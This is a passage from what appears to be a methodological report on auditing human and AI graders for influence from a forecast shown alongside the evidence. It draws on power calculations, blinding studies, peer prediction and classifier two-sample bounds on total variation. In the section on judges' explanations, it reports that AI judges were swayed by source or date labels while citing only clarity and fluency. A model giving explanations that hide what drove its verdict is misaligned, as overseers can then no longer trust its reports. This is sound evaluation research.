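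If an audit finds no clear effect, the reader needs to know how large an effect it could have missed. *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (2026), a study of privacy tests, recommends stating the smallest detectable difference for every comparison that shows no separation. At the usual 5% significance level, an audit has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors. In the redaction example with 200 migrations, the standard error was 3.1 points, so an audit of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 9 points. To have the same chance of detecting 3 points, the auditor would need roughly 1,700 migrations, if the verdicts changed about as often.

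### When an effect is small enough to ignore

To show that an effect is negligible, the auditor has to run an equivalence test, because an effect can be statistically insignificant without being negligible. The test assumes that the effect is at least as large as a chosen margin unless the data show otherwise. The auditor sets this margin before the audit, for example at 3 points in either direction, and afterwards calculates a 90% confidence interval for the effect. If the whole interval lies between −3 and +3, the auditor can conclude that the effect is smaller than 3 points. A true effect as large as the margin would produce such an interval at most 5% of the time.

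Suppose the pass rates after the two forecasts differ by only half a point. With 200 migrations, the interval runs from −4.6 to +5.6 points, which is too wide for the auditor to call the effect negligible. With 1,700, the interval narrows to about −1.2 to +2.2, which is enough to call it negligible. Similarly, with the warning that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested on the company's data, the wrong label changed GPT-4.1's accuracy by 0.00 points on average, but the 95% interval ran from −5.0 to +4.6, which is too wide to conclude that the warning removed the effect.

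Ku and Siddiqui apply a similar standard to positive findings. They accept one only if the interval excludes zero and lies entirely above a threshold of practical importance that the researchers chose in advance. If the data can't separate an effect from the noise, the result is inconclusive. An audit can therefore find that the influence is large enough to matter or too small to matter, or it can fail to settle the question, as many small audits will.

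An auditor who tries many replacements should also expect some false alarms. With 20 unrelated tests at the 5% level, one will come out significant on average even if the grader ignores every report. Yang and colleagues ran their main tests in groups of 12 and divided the 5% level by 12 to allow for this.

### A grader that ignores everything

A grader that passed every migration without reading the file would score perfectly on any test that compares its verdicts under two reports. To rule this out, the auditor needs a positive control that changes something the verdict should depend on.

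In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) ran such a check on a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B. For each medical conversation, they chose one grading criterion and had another model write one answer that met the criterion and one that broke it. A good judge should pass the first answer and fail the second, but the verdict reversed this way in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. They also reversed the criterion without changing the answer. The verdict then reversed in 16.8% of cases for answers by one model and 32.2% for answers by another.

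Some of these failures may come from the answers rather than the judge. The model that wrote the answers was also small, and although the researchers looked them over, some may not have met or broken the criterion as intended. Newer and larger judges may well do better. But finding that a forecast has no effect on a judge like this one should give an auditor little reassurance, because much of the evidence has no effect on the judge either.

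For the billing project, the auditor could edit a copy of the server log so that the first invoice run failed, then check that the grader now fails the migration. This tests whether the grader is using the evidence, which planting a blatant message in the forecast does not, since that tests the audit itself. The auditor can also compare the effect of the edited log with that of the forecast. If a pessimistic forecast lowers the pass rate by 4 points, the effect is small if the failed invoice run lowers it by 80 points, but worrying if the failed run lowers it by only 10.

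Yang and colleagues checked their method with a positive and a negative control. For the positive control, they changed a patient's gender and asked two Llama models whether the patient was male. The answers changed 87% and 96% of the time, far more often than after a paraphrase. For the negative control, they made the patient a year older, which shouldn't affect the answer. Four of their five measures showed no significant effect for the smaller model, and the fifth was borderline.

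### Whether a judge's explanation reveals the influence

Many AI judges explain their verdicts, but an auditor who reads the explanations can miss the influence completely. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash choose between pairs of answers and pairs of short stories, with labels giving each text's supposed source or date. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the other to 1950, but only 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. For Gemini the figures were 58% and 42%. Both judges explained their choices in terms of clarity, fluency and completeness, and never mentioned a label.

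Some of the smaller differences could be noise, since each figure comes from only 100 pairs and the study had no harmless edit for comparison. A date can also be a fair consideration for factual questions, and the date labels did affect the choice of answers more than the choice of stories. The judges were asked only for a brief reason why the chosen text was better, so they had little room to discuss the labels. Still, an auditor who relied on their explanations would have missed a shift of 30 points.

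An explanation can also change when the verdict doesn't. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, used five small open models as judges and showed them two paraphrases of the same summary. Some labels correctly stated whether a language model or an older program had written each version, some swapped the two, and some were placebos (impressive-looking badges that carried no information). Even when a judge's verdict stayed the same, its explanations with and without labels differed greatly. For two of the judges, a noticeable share of the explanations also echoed the label's description, and the placebo had about as much effect as the other labels.

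These results are hard to interpret, partly because Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals. They measure the difference between explanations on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 already means that the texts are unrelated. Their values of about 0.75 to 0.81 are surprisingly high for two explanations of the same verdict. With an ordinary prompt, the judges also moved in their verdicts towards the summary that the true labels favoured, but not towards the one that the reversed labels favoured. A judge that simply followed labels would have done both. The judges may partly have been reacting to the presence of a label, as GPT-4.1 did to the presence of an earlier score.

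Explanations are also noisy, apparently more so than verdicts. Siddiqui ran two Llama models three times on each of 50 cases at temperature zero. Ku and Siddiqui report that the decision varied in only 2 of the 100 combinations of model and case, but the wording of the reason varied in 40. Much of this variation may be trivial rephrasing, but an auditor should measure how much explanations change across repeated runs on the same file, and after a harmless edit, before using them as evidence.

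If the billing grader's explanation cites the forecast, for example by calling the reporting module "only the clean-up the adviser expected", the auditor can replace that phrase and see whether the verdict changes. The auditor should run the same test even if the grader never mentions the forecast.

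## Testing human graders

Unlike an AI judge, a person who has read the forecast can't grade the migration afresh. Even a month later, with the forecast removed, they may just repeat their first verdict. Showing the forecast only after the first verdict doesn't help much, because the grader may stick to that verdict to look consistent. The auditor therefore has to compare different people and choose at random which of them see the forecast.

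### The cost of using different people

Suppose 20 graders each judge the same 20 migrations. The auditor picks ten graders at random to receive the complete files and gives the other ten the same files without the forecasts. Strict and lenient graders are equally likely to be in either group, so the difference in pass rates estimates the average effect of the forecasts.

The human test takes many more verdicts than the same test on an AI judge. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the pass rate from 50% to 60%, the auditor needs about 385 verdicts in each group, even if all the verdicts are independent. With an AI judge as consistent as the one in the earlier redaction example, the auditor would need about 150 migrations, each graded twice. Detecting a rise of 5 points takes about 1,560 human verdicts in each group.

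One person's verdicts are not independent, because a lenient grader is lenient on every project. Let g be the standard deviation of the graders' own pass rates, and e the standard deviation of everything else that varies between verdicts. With n graders in each group and m projects per grader, the standard error of the difference is

√(2(g²/n + e²/(nm))).

If g is 10 points and e is 49, ten graders per group with 20 projects each give a standard error of 6.6 points. Adding projects per grader shrinks only the second term, so the standard error can't fall below 4.5 points unless the auditor recruits more graders.

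The auditor can instead give every grader the forecasts for a random half of the projects. Each grader's leniency then affects both halves equally and cancels out, and the same 400 verdicts give a standard error of 4.9 points. But the graders now know that forecasts exist, and after reading "minor clean-up" in several files, they may treat unfinished modules as clean-up in the others too. This would make the forecasts look less influential than they are.

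Both designs measure an average over graders, so a forecast that persuades some people and irritates others may seem to have no effect.

### What a blinded grader can guess

In medical research, a "blinded" grader doesn't know which treatment a patient received, but blinding can fail. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) excluded trials in which the assessors had clearly found out, for example because ceramic material from the new treatment showed up on the X-rays. Similarly, in the billing project, two extra engineers on the staff list might suggest that the adviser had predicted trouble.

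Such guesses make the influence look smaller than it is. If a fraction q of the blinded graders work out the forecast and it sways them as much as if they had read it, the measured effect is (1 − q) times the true one. The auditor can estimate q by asking the blinded graders whether the forecast was optimistic or pessimistic. If 20% have worked it out and the rest guess at random, 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% will answer correctly, and a true effect of 20 points will appear as 16.

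It is better to ask graders to guess the forecast before they read the server logs, and to ask what their guess is based on. A grader who has just decided that the migration failed may guess that the forecast was pessimistic because advisers are often right. Guesses would then beat chance even if the file contained no clues to the forecast.

### Diagnoses made with the test result in hand

In studies of diagnostic tests, the test result corresponds to the report and the final diagnosis to the label. Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, examined 184 studies of 218 tests to see which design faults were associated with higher apparent accuracy. They measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a positive result among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it. This ratio was about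 1.3 times as high (95% interval 1.0 to 1.9) when the person interpreting the reference test knew the result of the test under study. The effect could therefore be negligible or quite large, and the studies may also have differed in other ways.

Sometimes the test result is part of the diagnosis, which researchers call incorporation bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of a study of scans for faulty shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The study treated the decision to operate as proof of a fault, but doctors often use the scans to make that decision, so hiding the scans from whoever records it would not remove the bias.

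There is little direct evidence on the size of these biases. *Sources of variation and bias in studies of diagnostic accuracy* (Rutjes, 2004) reports limited evidence on the effect of knowing the test result and none on incorporation bias. Warnings in this field are based largely on reasoning about what could go wrong.

### Trials with two sets of assessors

Treatment trials provide better evidence, because some had blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same patients. In an often-cited trial of plasma exchange for multiple sclerosis, only the unblinded neurologists' assessments showed a significant effect of the treatment.

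Hróbjartsson and colleagues found 21 trials with usable results from both blinded and unblinded assessors, covering 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed. For each trial, they used each set of assessments to calculate an odds ratio, which is the odds of treatment failure in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group. They then divided the unblinded odds ratio by the blinded one. The average result was 0.64 (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96), so the unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by an average of 36% on this scale. The results for individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, and the researchers advise against using the average to correct any particular trial.

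The two kinds of assessor nevertheless agreed on a median of 78% of patients in the 12 trials with data on agreement. Reclassifying a median of 3% of the patients in a trial would have removed the bias. In the multiple sclerosis trial, that meant reclassifying two of the 140 patients. A hypothetical trial with 100 patients in each group shows how reclassifying so few patients can change a result.

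| Assessors | Failures among treated patients | Failures among controls | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | 30 | 40 | 0.64 |
| Unblinded | 24 | 40 | 0.47 |

The two sets of assessors differ on 6 of the 200 patients (3%), but the odds ratio falls by 26%. They could disagree about another 40 patients without affecting the result, if those disagreements went equally in both directions within each group. So even if graders with and without the forecast agree on most projects, an auditor can't conclude that the forecast has little influence.

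The unblinded assessors were also more lenient in general. They recorded 18% fewer failures than the blinded assessors in the control groups and 35% fewer in the treated groups. Only the extra leniency towards treated patients exaggerates the benefit. Some of this extra leniency may have a cause other than the lack of blinding, because the two assessments in every trial also differed in at least one other way, such as one assessor examining a wound and the other a photograph of it. The results did not clearly depend on these differences.

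*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (2016) lists similar findings for other subjective outcomes. On rating scales, unblinded assessment increased the apparent benefit by 0.23 standard deviations. For the time until an event, such as a disease getting worse, the ratio of the effects was 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93).

### A larger study that found no average effect

Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, expected to confirm these results but did not. Their study, MetaBLIND, covered 1,153 trials in 142 meta-analyses, each pooling trials of a similar treatment. They compared trials with and without blinding within each meta-analysis. For assessors of subjective outcomes, the average ratio of odds ratios was 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18), from 397 trials. It was 0.94 for the least subjective of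 these outcomes and 1.10 for the most subjective, the opposite of the expected order, although both intervals are wide.

Comparing separate trials is riskier than comparing two assessments of the same patients, because the trials differ in much besides blinding. For example, a trial that admits a broad range of patients may be less likely to use blinding or to find a large benefit, which could hide exaggeration by its assessors. But Moustgaard and colleagues think such differences would more often create an apparent effect of blinding than conceal a real one. Unblinded trials tend to have other weaknesses that also inflate results, though adjusting for three of these, one at a time, made little difference.

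Errors in classifying trials as blinded or unblinded could also have hidden an effect. The researchers counted a placebo-controlled drug trial as blinded if its report called it "double blind", unless the report said otherwise. They counted trials with unclear reports as unblinded. Assessors in some of the blinded trials may have worked out who received the treatment. Any such errors would pull the average ratio towards 1.

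The two studies also cover different kinds of trial. MetaBLIND could use only treatments for which some trials were blinded and some were not, so it excluded areas where every trial is blinded because researchers consider blinding so important. Trials with two sets of assessors are rare, and researchers may be more likely to pay for a second set when they suspect a bias. Most of the 21 trials tested surgery or other procedures, where the unblinded assessor may have had strong hopes for the result.

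The conflict is also smaller than it looks from the averages. The intervals of 0.43 to 0.96 and 0.86 to 1.18 overlap from 0.86 to 0.96, so both are consistent with an average exaggeration of between 4% and 14%.

Later work has not settled the matter. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (2023) concludes that unblinded assessors "probably" inflate benefits, based on comparisons within trials, but only that they "may" do so, based on comparisons between trials. For side effects, *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* (2024) compared 858 trials and found a ratio of 1.00 (0.94 to 1.07) for unblinded assessors. Its method could detect differences, since one of its analyses found ratios of about 0.64 for unblinded patients and 0.68 for unblinded healthcare providers. Assessors who hope a drug works may have weaker expectations about its side effects.

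The comparisons within trials are better evidence that knowing the treatment can sway an assessor, but MetaBLIND is a good reason not to assume that it usually does so by a third. An auditor therefore has reason to measure the effect on the graders being tested instead of borrowing a figure from medicine. Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend blinding where it is feasible.

### Correcting a machine's draft

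People who label data often correct a computer's attempt because that is faster than starting from nothing. Berzak and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, tested how this affects grammatical annotation. Their annotators marked how the words in a sentence depend on each other, some by editing the output of a parser, a program that does the same job. The edited annotations were closer to the parser's output and lower in quality than annotations based on human work. Researchers who scored the parser against the edited annotations would also have overestimated its accuracy.

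In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, GPT-4's suggestions inflated its own score in the same way. The problem is worse if a developer then uses the corrected labels to improve the judge. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, a blog post on AI judges, points out that the judge's errors then return to it as human feedback. The post also cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues, in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually accepted it, even when it was wrong.

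Labels made from scratch also have weaknesses. According to the same post, people find it hard to express the quality of a long answer as a single score, and they change their criteria as they read more answers. Two unaided graders may therefore disagree for reasons unrelated to any machine, so an auditor needs several per item to distinguish this disagreement from the effect of the draft.

Graders in the unaided control group may secretly use a language model. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that up to 40% of workers on one crowdsourcing platform used language models for a summarising task. If control graders consult the same model whose draft the other group sees, the two groups will look more alike and the audit will underestimate the draft's influence.

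How closely people follow a draft mark can depend on who they think produced it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a mark that was deliberately too harsh or too lenient. Separately, they randomly labelled the mark as a person's or an AI system's. The experts revised the mark, and the researchers measured how far the revised mark was from an objective rating.

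When the mark was too harsh, experts left an error 22% larger if it was labelled as an AI system's rather than a person's. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. An experiment with only lenient marks would have missed the effect, so an audit of human graders should include both harsh and lenient errors.

Goulas and colleagues attribute over half the effect to the experts' belief that the AI system was more able and more responsible for the harsh mark. This attribution is less certain, because the researchers randomized the labels but not the beliefs. The comparison isolates the effect of the label, but it doesn't show how the experts would have marked the work if they had seen no score.

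### Research after reading the answer

A grader who has read the forecast could still investigate the project independently. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tested whether such research corrects a wrong answer from an AI system. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and the invented language Lojban. Participants first said how likely each answer was, then read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research, they revised it again. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

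On average, the research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, including when the answer was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it and took this as support. But a layperson researching a difficult legal question can easily miss the relevant exception in 20 minutes. The research had some value, since confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right, but participants still ended up with 73% to 74% of their answers correct, about what they would have scored by accepting everything GPT-4 said.

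One group also received GPT-4's suggestions on what to research. The suggestions did not improve the group's accuracy, perhaps because many were unhelpful. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions for the wrongly answered questions would help a non-expert find the right answer.

The experiment can't show how much of the error came from reading GPT-4's answer, because both groups read it. A third group that did the same research without seeing the answer might have made many of the same mistakes. Recchia and colleagues also used an old model and people without the relevant expertise. Experts might well have caught more errors. Adding a third group would be expensive, since the two groups spent roughly 1,700 hours on research alone. The researchers had planned for a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of 4 questions out of 48.

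### When the auditor has only old records

Often the grading is already finished and nobody assigned the forecasts at random. The company may have five years of forecasts and verdicts and want to know whether the forecasts influenced the verdicts. Agreement between them is weak evidence of influence, since both may be right. Shared mistakes are more informative, at least on projects where someone later established the truth.

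In an invented example, a specialist firm investigated late projects and found which of four causes delayed each one. The adviser had named the wrong cause for 200 of them. One office's graders had read the adviser's forecasts before naming a cause, while another office's graders had judged the same 200 projects without the forecasts.

| Graders' finding | With the forecast | Without the forecast |
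|---|---|---|
| The right cause | 125 | 140 |
| The adviser's wrong cause | 50 | 30 |
| Another wrong cause | 25 | 30 |

The first office's graders, who had read the forecasts, made 75 mistakes, 50 of which matched the adviser's. The second office's graders matched the adviser's mistakes 30 times without reading the forecasts, because some causes are easy to confuse. The better estimate of the forecasts' effect is therefore 50 − 30 = 20 projects, or 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 18. An auditor who assumed that mistakes fell evenly on the three wrong causes would expect only 25 matches by chance and attribute the other 25 to the forecasts. The estimate of 20 could still be wrong if the first office had other reasons to make the adviser's mistakes, such as reading the same misleading email from a supplier.

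Verdicts with only two options are less useful for this test. If the right answer is "pass", everyone who is wrong says "fail", so all errors match. The auditor can then only check whether, on projects where the adviser was wrong, graders with the forecast are wrong more often than graders without it.

Shared errors can be misleading without a comparison group. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had three AI models forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models came from different companies and did not see each other's answers, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. The models and human forecasters also tended to err on similar kinds of question (a correlation of 0.87) when the questions were resolved before the release of ChatGPT, at a time when few people could have consulted such a model. That correlation rests on only five categories of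 question, but it fits the explanation that the models learned from human writing.

### Looking for agreement beyond the AI's answer

When nobody knows the right answers, an auditor can test whether a grader adds any information beyond the AI system's labels. Zhang and colleagues do this with a form of peer prediction. They collect the AI system's labels for the same items and compare graders only on items to which the system gave the same label.

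Suppose an AI system labelled 100 migrations "pass", and an auditor wants to score a grader, Ana. The auditor calculates how often Ana and a colleague give the same verdict on a migration, then subtracts how often Ana's verdict on one migration matches the colleague's verdict on a different one from the same 100. If Ana copies the AI system, she passes every migration. If the colleague passes 80% of them, Ana's verdicts match the colleague's 80% of the time in both comparisons, so her score is zero.

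Now suppose Ana reads the files and also passes 80% of projects. The two graders give the same verdict on 88% of projects because they notice the same faults. If we compared Ana's verdict on one project with the other grader's verdict on a different project, they would match by chance 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Ana's score is 0.88 − 0.68 = 0.20, and it comes entirely from things the AI system's label doesn't reveal.

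The method works against plain copying if, after accounting for the AI label, careful graders agree with each other more than copied answers agree with other people's answers. This held in two sets of human labels when the auditor and the cheating workers used the same AI model. If Ana and her colleague both copy a model other than the auditor's, that model's own mistakes can look like shared insight.

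An honest grader who has been swayed by the AI system's answer is harder to detect than one who copies it. Zhang and colleagues can guarantee good results against people who sometimes do the work and sometimes copy. Detecting someone who forms a judgement and then mixes it with the AI system's answer requires stronger assumptions, which failed in their data. A grader who reads the file and uses the forecast to decide close cases does something like this. A low score doesn't prove copying, since a careful grader who independently agrees with the AI system on everything would also score zero.

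### Before and after

An auditor can also compare pass rates before and after graders began to see the forecasts. Suppose the company started circulating forecasts to one office in January, and that office's pass rate rose from 50% to 62%. In another office, which received no forecasts, the pass rate rose from 51% to 58%. The projects may have been getting easier, so a reasonable estimate of the forecasts' effect is 12 − 7 = 5 percentage points. This estimate assumes that the two pass rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

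Spiro used the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 in a similar way, with 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open before and after it. The site's combined forecast moved towards AI models' predictions, with a correlation of 0.20 that chance would rarely produce. This could happen without AI influence, because people and AI models both tend to move towards the truth as news comes in. Spiro therefore ran a regression that controlled for the direction of the true outcome. With that control, people moved only an extra 0.2 points towards the AI forecast for every 10 points by which it had differed from the human one, with an interval from −0.3 to +0.7.

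The result doesn't rule out influence. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the AI models, so the forecasters had little reason to follow them. The AI predictions came from later models than the one people could have consulted in early 2023, which would make any copying harder to detect.

### A limit on tests of independence

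An auditor could instead use a test of conditional independence, which checks whether the verdict still depends on the forecast once everything else in the file is known. But when the data are continuous, such as costs or hours of downtime, Shah and Peters (2020) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no such test can work without further assumptions, however many records the auditor has.

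A test should rarely raise a false alarm. Suppose we require it to report dependence at most 5% of the time when the forecast and the verdict are independent given the file. Shah and Peters show that any test that meets this requirement for every possible continuous distribution also has at most a 5% chance of detecting dependence when it exists, for any kind of dependence and any number of records. Such a test is no better than raising an alarm at random 5% of the time.

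This is because the file can always contain a strange explanation for why the forecast and the verdict are related. Suppose the system was down for 2.0417 hours in one project and 2.0418 in another. In one case, the forecast sways the grader. In a second case, the grader ignores the forecast, but the later decimal places of the downtime happen to determine both the forecast and the verdict, so the verdict is independent of the forecast once we know the exact downtime. Because no two projects have exactly the same downtime, a finite set of records can look the same in both cases. A test that avoids false alarms in the second case must therefore miss the influence in the first.

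Nobody believes in the second world, and an auditor can rule it out by assuming that projects with nearly the same downtime have nearly the same chance of passing. Shah and Peters offer a test that uses assumptions of this kind. The auditor fits one model that predicts the forecast from the rest of the file and another that predicts the verdict from it. For each project, the auditor multiplies the two prediction errors. If unexpectedly optimistic forecasts tend to go with unexpectedly favourable verdicts, the products will be positive on average. The test statistic for n projects is

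T = √n × (average product) / (standard deviation of the products).

Without influence, T behaves like a draw from a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond about ±2 suggests dependence. The test is valid only if both models predict well enough. If they don't account for small projects getting both optimistic forecasts and lenient verdicts, the test will wrongly attribute the leniency to the forecasts. It can also miss influence that raises some verdicts and lowers others, since the positive and negative products cancel. And it can't correct for anything missing from the records, such as a conversation that both the adviser and the grader heard.

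Random assignment avoids the problem because the auditor knows each forecast's probability of being chosen and doesn't have to estimate it from the file. The randomisation test described earlier therefore keeps its false-alarm rate at 5%, however the verdicts depend on everything else, and it can still detect influence.

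## Measuring the influence with a classifier

A randomisation test can show that a forecast influenced the verdicts, but not by how much. For pass-or-fail verdicts on one project, the difference in pass rates measures the influence. Many graders write longer verdicts, such as a page of findings about what was finished and what broke. Hardly any two pages are identical, so the auditor can't count how often each one occurs. Instead, the auditor can train a classifier, a program that predicts from a page of findings whether the grader had seen the forecast. If the classifier beats chance on pages it wasn't trained on, the forecast probably changed something in them, and the classifier's accuracy sets a minimum on how much.

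### From accuracy to total variation

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes the procedure. The auditor labels each finding with its condition (forecast or no forecast), shuffles the findings and splits them into a training set and a test set. The auditor then trains a classifier on the training set to predict the condition, and counts its correct predictions on the test set. If the forecast makes no difference, about half the predictions will be correct.

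To see what a higher accuracy means, suppose that equal numbers of findings come from each condition. Let P be the distribution of findings with the forecast and Q the distribution without it. Any classifier amounts to a set S of findings for which it guesses "forecast", and it guesses "no forecast" for the rest. It is right about a finding from the first group with probability P(S), and about one from the second group with probability 1 − Q(S). Its accuracy A is the average of the two:

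A = ½P(S) + ½[1 − Q(S)] = ½ + ½[P(S) − Q(S)].

Since S is one possible event, P(S) − Q(S) can't exceed the total variation, and

A ≤ ½ + ½TV(P, Q), or equivalently TV(P, Q) ≥ 2A − 1.

The best classifier guesses "forecast" for the findings that are more likely with the forecast than without it. This maximizes P(S) − Q(S), so the best accuracy is one half plus half the total variation.

*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result and uses it to compare the traffic situations that self-driving cars meet in road tests. The classifier distinguished one week from another in the same region with 53.3% accuracy, so the total variation between weeks is at least 0.067. It distinguished two regions with 66.5% accuracy, so the total variation between regions is at least 0.330.

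A poor classifier understates the difference. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, show that the shortfall is twice the gap between the classifier's error rate and the lowest possible one. If the best possible classifier is right 65% of the time and the auditor's is right 60% of the time, the auditor estimates a difference of 0.20 when the true difference is 0.30. For normally distributed data, they also find that the estimate is more accurate when the distributions are far apart. Small influences are therefore harder to measure, and a classifier that does no better than chance is only weak evidence of no influence.

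### 600 correct guesses out of 1,000

In the formula, A is the classifier's accuracy over an endless supply of new findings, which the auditor can only estimate from a sample. Suppose the auditor sets aside 1,000 migrations that were not used in the training, and randomly assigns 500 to be graded with the forecast and 500 without it. An AI judge grades each migration once, in a separate session. The classifier guesses the condition correctly for 600 of the 1,000, so the best estimate of the total variation is 2 × 0.60 − 1 = 0.20.

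The true accuracy may be lower than 60% if the classifier was lucky. Hoeffding's inequality limits how lucky it is likely to have been. For n independent guesses, there is at most a 5% chance that the observed accuracy exceeds the true one by more than

√(ln 20 / 2n) = √(3.00 / 2,000) = 0.039.

The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the true accuracy is at least 0.561, and that the total variation is at least 2 × 0.561 − 1 = 0.12.

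Hoeffding's inequality holds for any sample size and any true accuracy, so its bound is conservative. With 1,000 guesses, the normal approximation is reliable enough and gives a tighter bound. The standard error of the accuracy is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000) = 0.0155, and the one-sided 95% lower bound is 1.645 standard errors below the estimate, at 0.5745. This gives a total variation of at least 0.15. Lu and colleagues use a refinement, the Wilson bound, which also gives 0.15 here.

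The classifier gives only lower bounds on the influence. The auditor can say that the influence is probably at least 0.15, but it could be much larger if the classifier did not detect all of it.

A lower bound is still more informative than a p-value, because an auditor needs to know whether the difference is large enough to matter. In a test on artificial data, Lu and colleagues got the same p-value, 0.012, for a small difference (53.1% classifier accuracy) and a large one (64.9%), because the number of random shuffles limited how small the p-value could be. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, add that two real distributions are hardly ever exactly equal, so with enough data a good classifier will find some difference almost every time.

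### Why the classifier must also see the project

Suppose the optimistic forecast reassures graders about small migrations but makes them suspicious of large ones, and that half the migrations are of each kind.

| Migrations | Pass rate without the forecast | Pass rate with the forecast | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 70% | 0.20 |
| Large | 50% | 30% | 0.20 |
| All | 50% | 50% | |

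A classifier given only the verdicts can't do better than chance, because half the migrations pass in either condition. A classifier that is also given the project file can predict "forecast" when a small migration passes or a large one fails. Among small migrations, it is correct for 70% of those graded with the forecast and 50% of those graded without it, or 60% overall. It is equally accurate on large migrations, so the total variation is 2 × 0.60 − 1 = 0.20, which is the average influence.

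This works in general, provided that the same mix of projects appears in both conditions. Let π(x) be the probability of drawing project x, and let P_x and Q_x be the distributions of its label with and without the forecast. The classifier now sees a pair, the project x and its label y. The pair has probability π(x)P_x(y) with the forecast and π(x)Q_x(y) without it. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences, so for the pairs it is

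½ Σ_x Σ_y |π(x)P_x(y) − π(x)Q_x(y)| = Σ_x π(x) × ½ Σ_y |P_x(y) − Q_x(y)| = Σ_x π(x) TV(P_x, Q_x).

Both terms contain the same factor π(x), so it factors out, leaving the average influence over projects. *A note on Sarnak processes* (2024) proves an identity of this kind for total variation, and *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making* (2022) uses the same step for a family of distance measures.

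If the mix of projects differs between the conditions, π(x) no longer cancels and the result can be badly wrong. For example, if the company had requested forecasts mainly for large migrations, the classifier could guess the condition from the size of the project and ignore the label. *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions* (2026) warns that standard tests can report a difference for this reason alone. Random assignment keeps the mix the same apart from chance imbalances, and grading every file in both conditions makes it identical. Chen and Lei (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, use the second approach for a related problem. They check a model's predicted probabilities by drawing an artificial label for each item and testing whether a classifier can distinguish the artificial labels from the real ones. Since both sets contain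 the same items, only the labels can differ.

The auditor can check the mix by training a second classifier on the project files without the labels, which should do no better than chance. *Mimic and Classify* (2018) bases a test of conditional independence on a similar comparison of a classifier's errors with and without one of the variables. If the second classifier beats chance, repeating the grading with a proper random assignment is better than subtracting one classifier's accuracy from the other's. This is impossible with old records, so the auditor has to test conditional independence instead, subject to the limits that Shah and Peters proved.

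A classifier also has to learn from the training projects which way the forecast will shift the verdict on a new project. It can do this if the direction depends on something visible in the file, such as the project's size. If the direction varies for no visible reason, the classifier will detect little influence even when the average influence is large.

The auditor could instead have each project graded many times and average the absolute differences in pass rate, but random variation would then look like influence. Suppose a grader has a 50% chance of passing any project, with or without the forecast, and grades each one ten times in each condition. The two pass rates for a project will differ by 0.18 on average, even though the forecast has no influence. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) counts how many individual verdicts flip when an AI judge gets some extra context.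 This also stops opposite changes from cancelling out, but it includes flips that would have happened without the extra context. A safer method is to use some of a project's gradings to find the direction of the effect and the rest to measure its size, with equal numbers from both conditions in each part.

### The average and the worst case

Della Penna's ε covers the worst case, whereas the classifier measures an average. An average influence of 0.20 could mean 0.20 on every project, or 0.80 on a quarter of the projects and none on the others. The largest influence can't be smaller than the average, so the classifier's lower bound also holds for the worst case, but the actual worst case may be much higher. This matters if advisers can choose their projects, because they will prefer the ones where the grader is easily swayed.

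The auditor can look for concentrated influence by searching the training data for the kind of project with the largest effect, then measuring the effect on test projects of that kind. If 250 of the 1,000 test migrations belong to the vulnerable quarter and the classifier gets 90% of them right, the estimate for that quarter is 0.80 and the normal approximation gives a lower bound of 0.74. Searching the test data for the most affected projects would exaggerate the result, because some projects will appear badly affected just by chance.

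### Unequal groups and rare signs

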